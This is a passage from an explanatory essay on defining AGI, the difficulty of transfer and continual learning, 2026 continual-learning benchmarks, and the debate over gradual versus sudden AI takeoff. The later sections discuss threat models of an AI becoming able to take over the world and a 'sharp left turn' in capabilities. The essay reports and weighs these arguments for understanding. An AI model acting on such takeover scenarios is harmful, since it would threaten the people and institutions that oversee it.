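A more modest reply is to state the resources a test allows, as *The Relativity of AGI* requires. A test might allow fifty examples, one hour and ten pounds' worth of computing. A machine could then need less time than people but more examples, and both results would be informative. The drawback is that intelligence no longer has a single figure, and whether a machine matches human efficiency depends on which resource matters most to the person asking.

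This is the most serious of the three objections. The definition can still rank similar machines, but its comparison of machines with humans is partly a convention. The rival definitions are not much better. Aguilera Briones notes of the ability profile, for example, that a century of testing people doesn't establish that the same tests measure the same thing in machines.

### An expert that can't learn and a beginner that can

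One hypothetical system, Veteran, does most existing desk work better than specialists and without supervision, but needs a million examples to learn anything new. Another, Newcomer, starts with almost no knowledge but can learn any skill a human can, from as few examples as a human needs.

| Definition | Is Veteran general? | Is Newcomer general on its first day? |
|---|---|---|
| Economically valuable work | Yes, if desk work is most of the total | No |
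| Levels of performance | Unclear | No, "emerging" at most |
| Profile of abilities | No, about 90% at most | No, about 70% at most |
| Reward across all environments | Lower score | Higher score |
| Efficient learning | No | Yes |

Veteran's place among the levels is unclear because Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills but don't specify how quickly a system must learn them. In the ability profile, Veteran could earn full marks for everything except long-term memory storage. Newcomer would lose the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The formula for reward across all environments has no pass mark, so it can only rank the two.

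An employer with a backlog of ordinary work would choose Veteran. But after enough training, Newcomer could do everything Veteran does, and Veteran would fall behind as the work changed. This is the best argument for putting learning at the centre of the definition. Newcomer's need for training is also a reason not to treat its first day as the day AI transforms the economy.

### How the definition changes the history

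*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from different definitions. Aguilera Briones cites survey forecasts with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The forecasts are now old, but the 69-year gap shows how much the wording of the question matters.

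The definition also affects whether progress looks gradual. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. Over roughly the same period, AI's rating on the DeepMind levels did not change. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the DeepMind paper's 2025 update still put AI at "emerging".

Even a graded score depends on how its parts are combined. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, and a simple average lets other strengths make up for that. Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), prefers a measure built from a family of averages, some of which penalise weak abilities heavily. One of these averages, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The table shows the geometric mean for the published scores and for a hypothetical GPT-5 with one extra point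 for memory storage.

| System | Simple average | Geometric mean | Reaches 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | No |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | No |
| GPT-5 with one point for memory storage | 58% | 49% | No |

The same small improvement raises one measure by one point and another by 49. Fourati's own measure combines results from across the family, so it would change less than the geometric mean alone.

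The essay *Continual Learning* draws a stronger conclusion from the zeros. If an essential ability has made no measurable progress, there is no trend to extend, so nobody can forecast when AGI will arrive. That conclusion is too strong if the zeros only mean that improvements were too small to earn a point. But the essay does identify a weakness in forecasts that extend the average, which can keep rising for years while an essential ability stays at zero.

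A pass mark can also make steady progress look like a sudden arrival. A system at the 48th percentile of skilled adults on every task is "emerging". If it reaches the 52nd a year later, it becomes "competent" on all of them at once. Morris and colleagues add that progress itself may be uneven between levels, since a system that acquires the ability to learn new skills may reach the next level faster. If AGI is defined by learning, it arrives when that acceleration starts, whereas under OpenAI's charter it arrives later, once the system has learned most jobs. That later arrival might seem sudden to someone using the charter, but someone using the first definition would consider it the expected result of already having an AGI.

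## Why learning that carries over between tasks is hard

Past experience helps with a new task only if the two have something in common, and a learner usually has to work out what they share before it has much data about the new task. Some of the difficulty is mathematical and would affect any learner, and the rest comes from how neural networks store what they learn.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

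Suppose mushrooms differ only in three yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap is red. That makes eight kinds, which can be divided into poisonous and safe in 256 ways. Someone has tested six kinds and wants to predict the other two. Four of the 256 divisions fit the results so far, and each untested kind is poisonous in two of those four. If every division was equally likely to begin with, every method of prediction is right half the time on average, whether it assumes that similar mushrooms have similar effects or assumes the opposite.

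This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. Every learning method gets 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) traces the result to the assumption that all problems are equally likely, which means that training data provides no evidence about unseen cases.

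Real problems are not spread evenly over the possible ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that almost all possible datasets have no pattern. A random string of bits has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being printable by a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself, while real datasets can be compressed by far more than 21 bits. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure. Even language models with random weights favoured simple sequences, so neural networks and real data seem to share a bias towards simple patterns.

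In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert cautions that showing some problems are likelier than others doesn't show which method to use. A method does well only if its assumptions match the problems it meets, and if it beats random guessing on some problems, it must lose by as much on the rest. Scientists usually choose the method that does best on data held back from training. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that does worst would work equally well. Wolpert notes that nobody has managed to write down the assumption about the world that justifies the usual choice.

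The theorem is a poor argument against AGI, because AGI would only have to work in this world. But the same counting argument applies to whole tasks. If the solution to one task contained no information about the next, a system that had learned a thousand tasks would have no advantage over a beginner on the next one.

### How related tasks share the cost of learning

When tasks do have something in common, the saving can be large. Every task of recognising a handwritten character becomes easier once a program corrects for tilt and size, so a program that faces many such tasks needs to learn the correction only once. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Baxter calculated how much this saves. His network has a shared part, which turns the raw input into useful features, and a small separate part for each task. The number of examples needed for each task grows roughly in proportion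 to

$$m = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

$n$ is the number of related tasks the network learns together, $a$ is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ is the number of extra examples needed to find those features. The table uses invented values of 50 for $a$ and 5,000 for $b$.

| Related tasks | Examples per task | Total | Total if learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
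| 1 | 5,050 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 10 | 550 | 5,500 | 50,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 505,000 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 55,000 | 5,050,000 |

Once the network has good features, another task of the same type needs only about 50 examples. If $a$ were 5,000 and $b$ were 50, learning 100 tasks together would reduce the number of examples needed per task only from 5,050 to about 5,000. The saving depends on how much of the learning the tasks share. In an earlier paper, *Learning Model Bias*, Baxter suggests that people can learn a face from a single example because nearly all the work of recognising faces is common to every face.

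An experiment in the same paper shows why one task isn't enough. The inputs were strings of ten bits, each with one to four 1s, and the right answer in every task depended only on the number of 1s. A network that learned a single task got it completely right, but its features didn't distinguish between strings with two, three and four 1s, because the task didn't require it. With five tasks, the network loosely separated strings by their number of 1s, and with 13 it separated them perfectly.

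Baxter's guarantee covers only new tasks from the same "environment" as the old ones, and it holds only on average. If the average error on new tasks is 2%, as many as a tenth of them could have an error of 20% or more. The number of tasks needed to learn good features also rises with $b$. Baxter calls the theoretical number very large, though he expects fewer tasks to be needed in practice.

### When the new data differ from the old

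Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what happens when the data change. In their example, a company trains a spam filter on its current users' email and then gives it to a new user. The current users' email is the source, and the new user's is the target. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as more unlabelled email becomes available, their result is

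$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

The filter's error rates on the source and the target are $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$.

The distance $d$ between the two collections of email depends on the rules the filter could have learned. It does not depend on which messages are spam. Any two of these rules disagree on some fraction of the old email and some fraction of the new email, and $d$ is twice the largest difference between those fractions across all pairs of rules. If two rules agree on nearly all the old email but disagree on half of the new, the old email gave the filter almost no basis for choosing between them.

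The last term, $\lambda$, measures how well one rule can fit both users. It is the lowest error, summed over the source and the target, that any single rule can achieve.

Suppose the filter is wrong on 4% of the old email, half of $d$ is 10 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 3 points. Its error for the new user is then at most 17%. Now suppose the new user is a pharmacist, who wants to read the drug offers that everyone else marks as spam. No single rule suits both the pharmacist and the old users, so $\lambda$ might be 30 points. If the other terms stay the same, the upper limit rises to 44%, close to the 50% error of tossing a coin. The filter might do better, because the formula only limits how large the error can be.

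A learner can estimate $d$ from unlabelled email, roughly by training a second program to distinguish old messages from new ones. But $\lambda$ depends on which of the new messages are spam, and the learner doesn't have those labels. It therefore can't determine whether the old rule still applies, even when it detects that the new email looks different.

A more flexible learner doesn't remove the problem. If the filter can take the user's job into account, one rule can work for both the pharmacist and everyone else, which lowers $\lambda$. But a learner with more rules to choose from has more pairs of rules that might classify the new email differently, so $d$ can rise.

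A few labelled messages from the new user help a lot. Ben-David and colleagues combined a small amount of target data with plentiful source data, weighting each according to the distance between the two and how much of each they had. In classifying reviews as positive or negative, the best mixtures beat using only source data, only target data, or equal weights.

### Negative transfer and catastrophic forgetting

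With enough labelled email, the pharmacist would be better off with a filter trained from scratch. This is negative transfer, which happens when a learner carries over an assumption that is false in the new task. It is compatible with Baxter's formula, even though extra tasks can only reduce $b/n$, because the formula concerns the gap between performance on the training data and performance on new cases. If no set of features suits all the tasks, the network can do badly on both the training data and new cases, and the gap will be small.

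Learning a new task can also damage old skills, which is the negative backward transfer that Thórisson and colleagues described. In neural networks this is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because successive tasks share the same weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) dates its discovery to 1989.

Learning a new task can make a model worse at an old one, even in a model with only two weights. In task A, the model has to output 10 by adding its two weights. In task B, it has to output 2 using the first weight alone. After learning A, both weights are 5. Training on B lowers the first weight to 2 and leaves the second at 5, because the second has no effect on B. The model now gets B right but outputs 7 for A. Weights of 2 and 8 would have solved both tasks, but training on B did nothing to push the second weight towards 8.

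Most of the standard remedies date from 2016 and 2017. *Replay* mixes old examples into the new training, which in this case would lead the model to 2 and 8. *Regularisation* penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *Distillation* trains the updated network to keep giving the old network's answers, and *architectural expansion* adds new weights for new tasks. More recent methods freeze a pretrained network and train a small set of extra weights for each task. All of these have drawbacks. Replay requires keeping the old data, and freezing a network prevents it from improving its old skills as well as from forgetting them.

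### Sutton and Sutskever on poor transfer

Two prominent researchers argued in late 2025 that these problems are still fundamental. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the more sweeping claim. In *Richard Sutton*, a September interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He argued that training adjusts a network's weights until it solves the problems it has been given, and that when several solutions fit, nothing in the method favours those that generalise well. When a network does generalise well, Sutton credits researchers who tried different designs until one worked.

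Patel objected that language models had progressed from simple sums to Mathematical Olympiad problems, which looks like widening generalisation. Sutton replied that there may be only one way to solve such problems, and that finding it isn't generalisation. He added that nobody knows what the models had seen in training, so their successes are hard to interpret.

Sutton is right about the training data, but his claim that nothing favours good solutions is too strong. The bias towards simple patterns that Goldblum and colleagues found is present even before training. Sutton could correctly answer that people designed the networks that have this bias, but that would only settle who deserves credit for transfer, not how much of it there is.

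Some of the popular evidence for Sutton's view is also weak. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* notes that DeepMind's MuZero could play 57 Atari games but couldn't have played a 58th. However, MuZero, like AlphaZero, learned each game separately, and Sutton told Patel that a single agent for all the games was never the aim. The example therefore hardly tests whether a network could transfer what it learned from one game to another.

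Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the narrower claim, in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also design training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models score so well on tests but still make odd mistakes at work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

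Sutskever's other argument is about sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain that, since our ancestors needed to see and move well for millions of years. It can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming from so little data, because those skills are too recent. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning.

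This is plausible, but it rests on examples, and the comparison leaves out earlier learning. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever could only answer that such people have "it". Counting all earlier learning on both sides would probably still favour the student, since Sutskever calls the amount of pretraining data staggering, but the size of the advantage is unknown.

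Sutton and Sutskever both conclude that AI systems need to keep learning after release. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, because each workplace has its own clients, habits and preferences. Sutskever imagines a superintelligence that starts out like an eager fifteen-year-old, knowing rather little, and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. His view, like the proposal for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, treats learning as more important than finished skills. Sutskever also doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale alone would transform what models can do.

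### The reply from scale and in-context learning

One answer, based on Baxter's formula, is that pretraining covers so many tasks that $b/n$ becomes tiny and each later task needs little more than $a$ examples. On this view, a language model needs a huge amount of data to find good features, which it learns once and then reuses in everything it does. All the text on the internet may not count as one environment in Baxter's sense, so his guarantee may not strictly apply, and how much data pretraining saves on later tasks has to be measured.

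The other answer is in-context learning. Sutton said that language models don't change when something unexpected happens, which is true only of their weights. Patel replied that they do change within their context, since a model working on a math problem may abandon a failing approach and try another.

The harness can extend this by saving notes from one job and adding them to the input for the next. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a response to the interview, argues that continual learning can therefore be a property of a whole system even if the language model inside it never changes. The *Continual Learning Exam* likewise defines a learner broadly, as a set of weights plus a store of saved information, and counts lasting improvements to either as learning.

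Writing a note can't overwrite a skill stored in the weights, which is a clear advantage. But the model has to find the right note and apply it correctly every time, and a note can be wrong or out of date. Sutton would rather have new knowledge go straight into the weights.

### Continual learning in 2026

Researchers began testing this reply properly in 2026. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests agents on sequences of related problems in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with cryptic labels. The agent isn't told which prices are in cents and which are in dollars. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so an agent that remembers how the database works should improve. Halfway through,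 the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its earlier experience, then divided the difference in scores by the largest possible gain. If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, 25.4%, when its input included the full history of its earlier work. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad it had to update itself. ACE, a dedicated memory system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often relied too heavily on the latest problem, or kept an early mistaken belief after feedback had contradicted it. The second failure is negative transfer from an agent's own earlier work.

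These results count against Sutton's strongest claim, because the systems did improve with experience. They also show that in-context learning is a weak substitute for what he wants. The best method kept the whole history in the model's input, which becomes impossible once the history is too long to fit. A gain of 25% doesn't mean a quarter of human ability, because nobody knows the best possible way to learn many of these tasks.

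The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, is larger and closer to office work. It has 120 tasks drawn from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, which an agent must pass in order, and later levels draw on what the agent did and learned in earlier ones. All 17 systems tested had frozen weights but could save information between tasks. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. GPT-5.6-Sol passed 33.2% of the levels. Stronger models have come out since.

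The exam's designers read these scores as evidence that sustained learning is difficult for current systems. The scores alone don't establish that, because a system that fails one level also forfeits all later levels. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing any level it reached would pass about 46% of all levels and complete about 24% of the tasks, which is very close to the best system's result. The best system may still have learned something, since the later levels may be harder. To find out, researchers would need to make the comparison that Asawa and colleagues made, in which the same system attempts the same levels without its earlier experience.

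Researchers are now extending such tests to AI research. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) has agents carry out a series of machine-learning projects and measures how earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it tries and how well it does.

The *Continual Learning Exam* also ranks systems by how much of the learning process they control. It places Claude Cowork and Codex on the lowest of five tiers, where people write the rules for what a system remembers and reuses. They show early signs of the second tier, where the agent makes those decisions itself. A system must reach the third tier to adapt its way of learning to an unfamiliar field and carry over useful knowledge without people designing a new procedure.

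## The case that progress will be gradual

If transfer is hard for several unrelated reasons, researchers will probably solve the problem in pieces, and systems will become more general a little at a time. People who expect gradual progress also argue that many people are trying to build general ability because it is valuable, so somebody will usually sell a weaker version before anyone builds a stronger one.

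### Hanson and the thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made an early version of the case in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might quickly become vastly more capable. Hanson did not deny that growth could speed up, but he argued against a "local" explosion, in which one small team with few resources finds a big innovation in AI software and leaves everyone else behind (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

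*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts, one of which describes an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The company plans to keep the better tools to itself, use them to make even better ones, and stop only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

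Hanson thinks something close to this experiment has already happened. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped them much, because a good tool also needs "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

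Yudkowsky objected that the important thing is how directly a competitor's output feeds into its next improvement. The objection is fair here because a mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't make the programmer cleverer. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about a system that could improve its own thinking.

Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, calls Hanson's more general idea "lumpiness", which is how much AI progress comes from a few big improvements rather than a steady series of small ones. One competitor can pull far ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices, but less easily if rivals can learn what it is doing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also expects intelligence to consist of many tools, none of them fully general, because most of the value in tools comes from the specific ones.

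This last expectation has not held up well. A single language model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions with the same weights. Hanson's timing also looks doubtful, since he told Bergal in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. But a general tool can still come from thousands of small insights, so the success of language models doesn't refute his claim that progress comes in small steps.

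### Christiano and the slightly worse system

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revived the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. For almost anything people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If that version is worth nearly as much, somebody will build it first. Suppose a company could spend $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, somebody would have spent $5 billion to train a less capable one that could still transform the world, and would have made enormous profits for those six months.

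The argument assumes that many people are already working on the problem. In a published conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that progress can jump where few people have made an effort (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He explained AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, by saying that individual programmers had written the best earlier programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. Even so, he thought the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected no such easy gains in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars, though he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

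Christiano put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to grow enormously, along with spending on computer hardware. That growth has largely happened. By 2025 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mostly for AI. He also expected rivals to erode the very high markup on Nvidia's AI chips, but Nvidia kept its large margins and became one of the world's most valuable companies. This suggests that a gap can stay open for years even when closing it would be extremely profitable, though a lasting lead in chips isn't a jump in AI ability.

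Christiano expects gradual progress to be very fast. He imagines AI doubling the productivity of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. In *Takeoff speeds* he wrote that a slow takeoff would give AI "a larger impact on the world, sooner", because weaker systems would change the economy before the strongest ones existed. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues for the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because people hear "slow" as a prediction of longer timelines.

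Yudkowsky also objects to "sooner", which is true only if the date of superintelligence is fixed. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually put that date later. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate, reports that Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Human evolution is the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzee and human brains are biologically similar, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. Christiano answers that natural selection wasn't favouring chimpanzees that were good at science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that had mattered little to survival. AI companies, by contrast, want useful products and will take any easy gain in usefulness as soon as they find it. If he is right, jumps should be rarer in measures that people are working hard to improve.

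### How language models became the model case

The clearest example of smooth progress in AI is the accuracy with which language models predict text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of many sizes and recorded the average penalty per token, also called the loss. When they chose the model's size well and had enough data, the loss $L$ fell with the computing power $C$ used in training roughly as

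$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

This is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by the same proportion, here about 11%. A model with a loss of 3 bits per token would improve to about 2.67 bits with ten times the computing power and 2.38 bits with a hundred times. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computing power. Similar laws held for model size and amount of data, some over a more than ten-millionfold range. The network's depth and width made little difference within wide limits, which suggested that steady investment mattered more than finding a secret design.

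Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. According to the 2020 results, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter as many weights and more than four times as much text.

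"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fits a formula that gives a loss of about 2.88 bits per token for Gopher and 2.79 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla reflected a major discovery about how to train language models, but its loss was only 3% lower, much as Christiano's view would predict. A small change in loss can still make a noticeable difference to what a model can do, however. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on an exam covering 57 subjects.

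Models also became more useful from one release to the next. When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked in September 2021, OpenAI had recently released Codex, a language model for writing computer code. Yudkowsky thought the technology had appeared suddenly and at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was still almost useless and would improve steadily, from bad coding assistants to slightly less bad ones. He expected programming to become much faster well before anything more dramatic happened.

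That is broadly what happened, but Christiano underestimated the pace. He guessed that Codex might quickly reach an annual revenue of less than $10 million and then double it each year, which would make at most $160 million by 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had reached an annual rate of $1 billion within six months of its general release. Coding assistants had been improving for four years by then, but Claude Code's revenue still looked like a jump. Christiano had pointed out that the size of the steps would depend partly on when companies decided to release products.

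### Smooth curves that can hide a step

Yudkowsky objects that progress may look smooth only in hindsight, once somebody has found the right measure to plot. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year, although nobody can yet measure it properly. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but nobody could use it as a warning.

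The objection about hindsight doesn't apply to language models' loss. Kaplan and colleagues published their curves in January 2020, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, and developers then used such curves to plan larger models.

A harder objection to answer is that a smooth loss curve can hide a sudden gain in an important ability. The loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on multiplying large numbers, and a model goes from a penalty of 5 bits on those tokens to none. It has mastered multiplication, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.005 bits, too little to notice on the graph. Many skills could appear suddenly while the average fell smoothly, and researchers disagree about whether the apparent jumps known as emergent abilities are examples.

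Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether curves of loss against model size would look distinctive when a model reached the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked whether transformers, the network design behind GPT-3, had caused a jump on such graphs. Christiano thought they hadn't, though he had only one good graph in mind. Yudkowsky then suggested that a decisive new method might at first do little for existing tasks and improve much faster on tasks that few people were studying. No existing graph would show that, so the suggestion is hard to refute or to use as a forecast.

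The loss curves also cover only pretraining, which accounts for a shrinking share of progress because more of the recent gains have come from later stages.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. Its researchers started with inventions that they or others suspected of causing a jump, then chose related measures they could find data for. They decided whether each trend had been linear or exponential, calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each jump equaled, and judged whether the trend was clear enough to make the jump convincing.

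Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. Twelve had a convincing jump of at least a century, and ten events caused these larger jumps.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
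| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
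| New superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps made less practical difference than their size would imply. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

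This fits Christiano's argument that jumps are rarer in what people care about most. Grace separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well a product does its main job, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends in main performance had two jumps in total, neither as large as a century of progress at the earlier rate. Six trends is a very small sample, and Grace had not investigated the pattern in depth.

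Other cases show how steady progress can produce a jump. The first successful aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles per hour. An Atlantic crossing at that speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were much faster. The first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped even though range and speed had both improved in smaller steps.

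Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer example. An unpowered projectile has to start very fast to travel that far, so any missile with enough range was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. The time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this. A jump in AI might be predictable too, but forecasters would first have to know which ability was limiting the others.

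Nuclear weapons are the case people most often compare with AGI. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump. The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. By the time scientists realised such weapons were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale, and the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion in 2018 money.

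AI is only partly like this. Researchers have been trying to build general AI since the 1950s, and companies were already spending heavily on language models, so neither the idea nor the money would be a surprise. Nobody knows whether general intelligence has anything like a critical mass.

The investigation included only two trends in AI, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The best chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018, and the most striking result was only four years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend in recognising images, although the earlier trend covered just two years. These results support the gradual view, but both trends measure performance on narrow tasks.

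### What the base rate implies

AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps, so its figures probably overstate how common jumps are. For comparison, Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* examined 50 technologies and found large jumps in 12. If a third of those hold up under closer study, about 4 of the 50, or 8%, have had a large and convincing jump.

The right base rate also depends on the question. In the AI Impacts data, the average trend had a large, convincing jump only about once in a thousand years, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. The 14% is more relevant to AGI, because AGI is a level of ability and could be reached at any date. It is still probably too high because of how AI Impacts chose its trends. At that rate, a jump to AGI would be unlikely but not remarkable. Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress.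 Of the 15 trends with a sharp change in rate, 14 had at least one that coincided with a jump.

A base rate is useful only if AGI resembles the technologies used to calculate that rate. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson argues that research on economic growth is the best guide because it comes closest to dealing with broad growth in capabilities. Yudkowsky prefers comparisons with human evolution, nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers. Alexander calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one analogy with another.

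Yudkowsky objects more specifically that most of the technology may bring little of the benefit. A year before Bitcoin, he says, there was no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also thinks important inventions often come from outside the area where everyone is investing. The Wright brothers' spending was a tiny part of all spending on transport, so heavy investment in trains and ships did not ensure that somebody would build a slightly worse aeroplane first.

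The same could happen in AI despite the enormous sums now going into language models. Competition makes a jump less likely with the methods most companies are using. But if continual learning turns out to need a method that only one small group is pursuing, other companies may have no slightly worse version to sell first.

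## The case that general intelligence has a sharp threshold

Several AI theorists expect one discovery, or one more step in training, to make a system much better at almost everything. Yudkowsky defended a version of this view against Hanson in 2008. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, later gave this jump its well-known name, the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some team's AI will begin to generalise well far outside its training. It would then master fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats, much as people reached the moon although evolution had never selected for rocket engineers.

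Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2023 that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, expects the jump to general intelligence to come from a new kind of AI, not from better language models.

### Humans and chimpanzees

A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same parts, with no extra module for engineering. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that our ancestors' brains grew gradually. Yet humans have traveled to the moon, while chimpanzees can't build even a bicycle. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a modest change to the same kind of brain had an enormous effect, and that the same can probably happen with AI.

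They compare this with nuclear fission, in which each neutron leads on average to $k$ new ones. If $k$ is below 1, a single neutron leads to $1/(1-k)$ neutrons in all, which is 2 when $k$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the reaction sustains itself. A little more uranium is enough to reach that point, and nothing new happens inside any atom there. The example also suggests there might be some warning, because the total rises steeply well before $k$ reaches 1.

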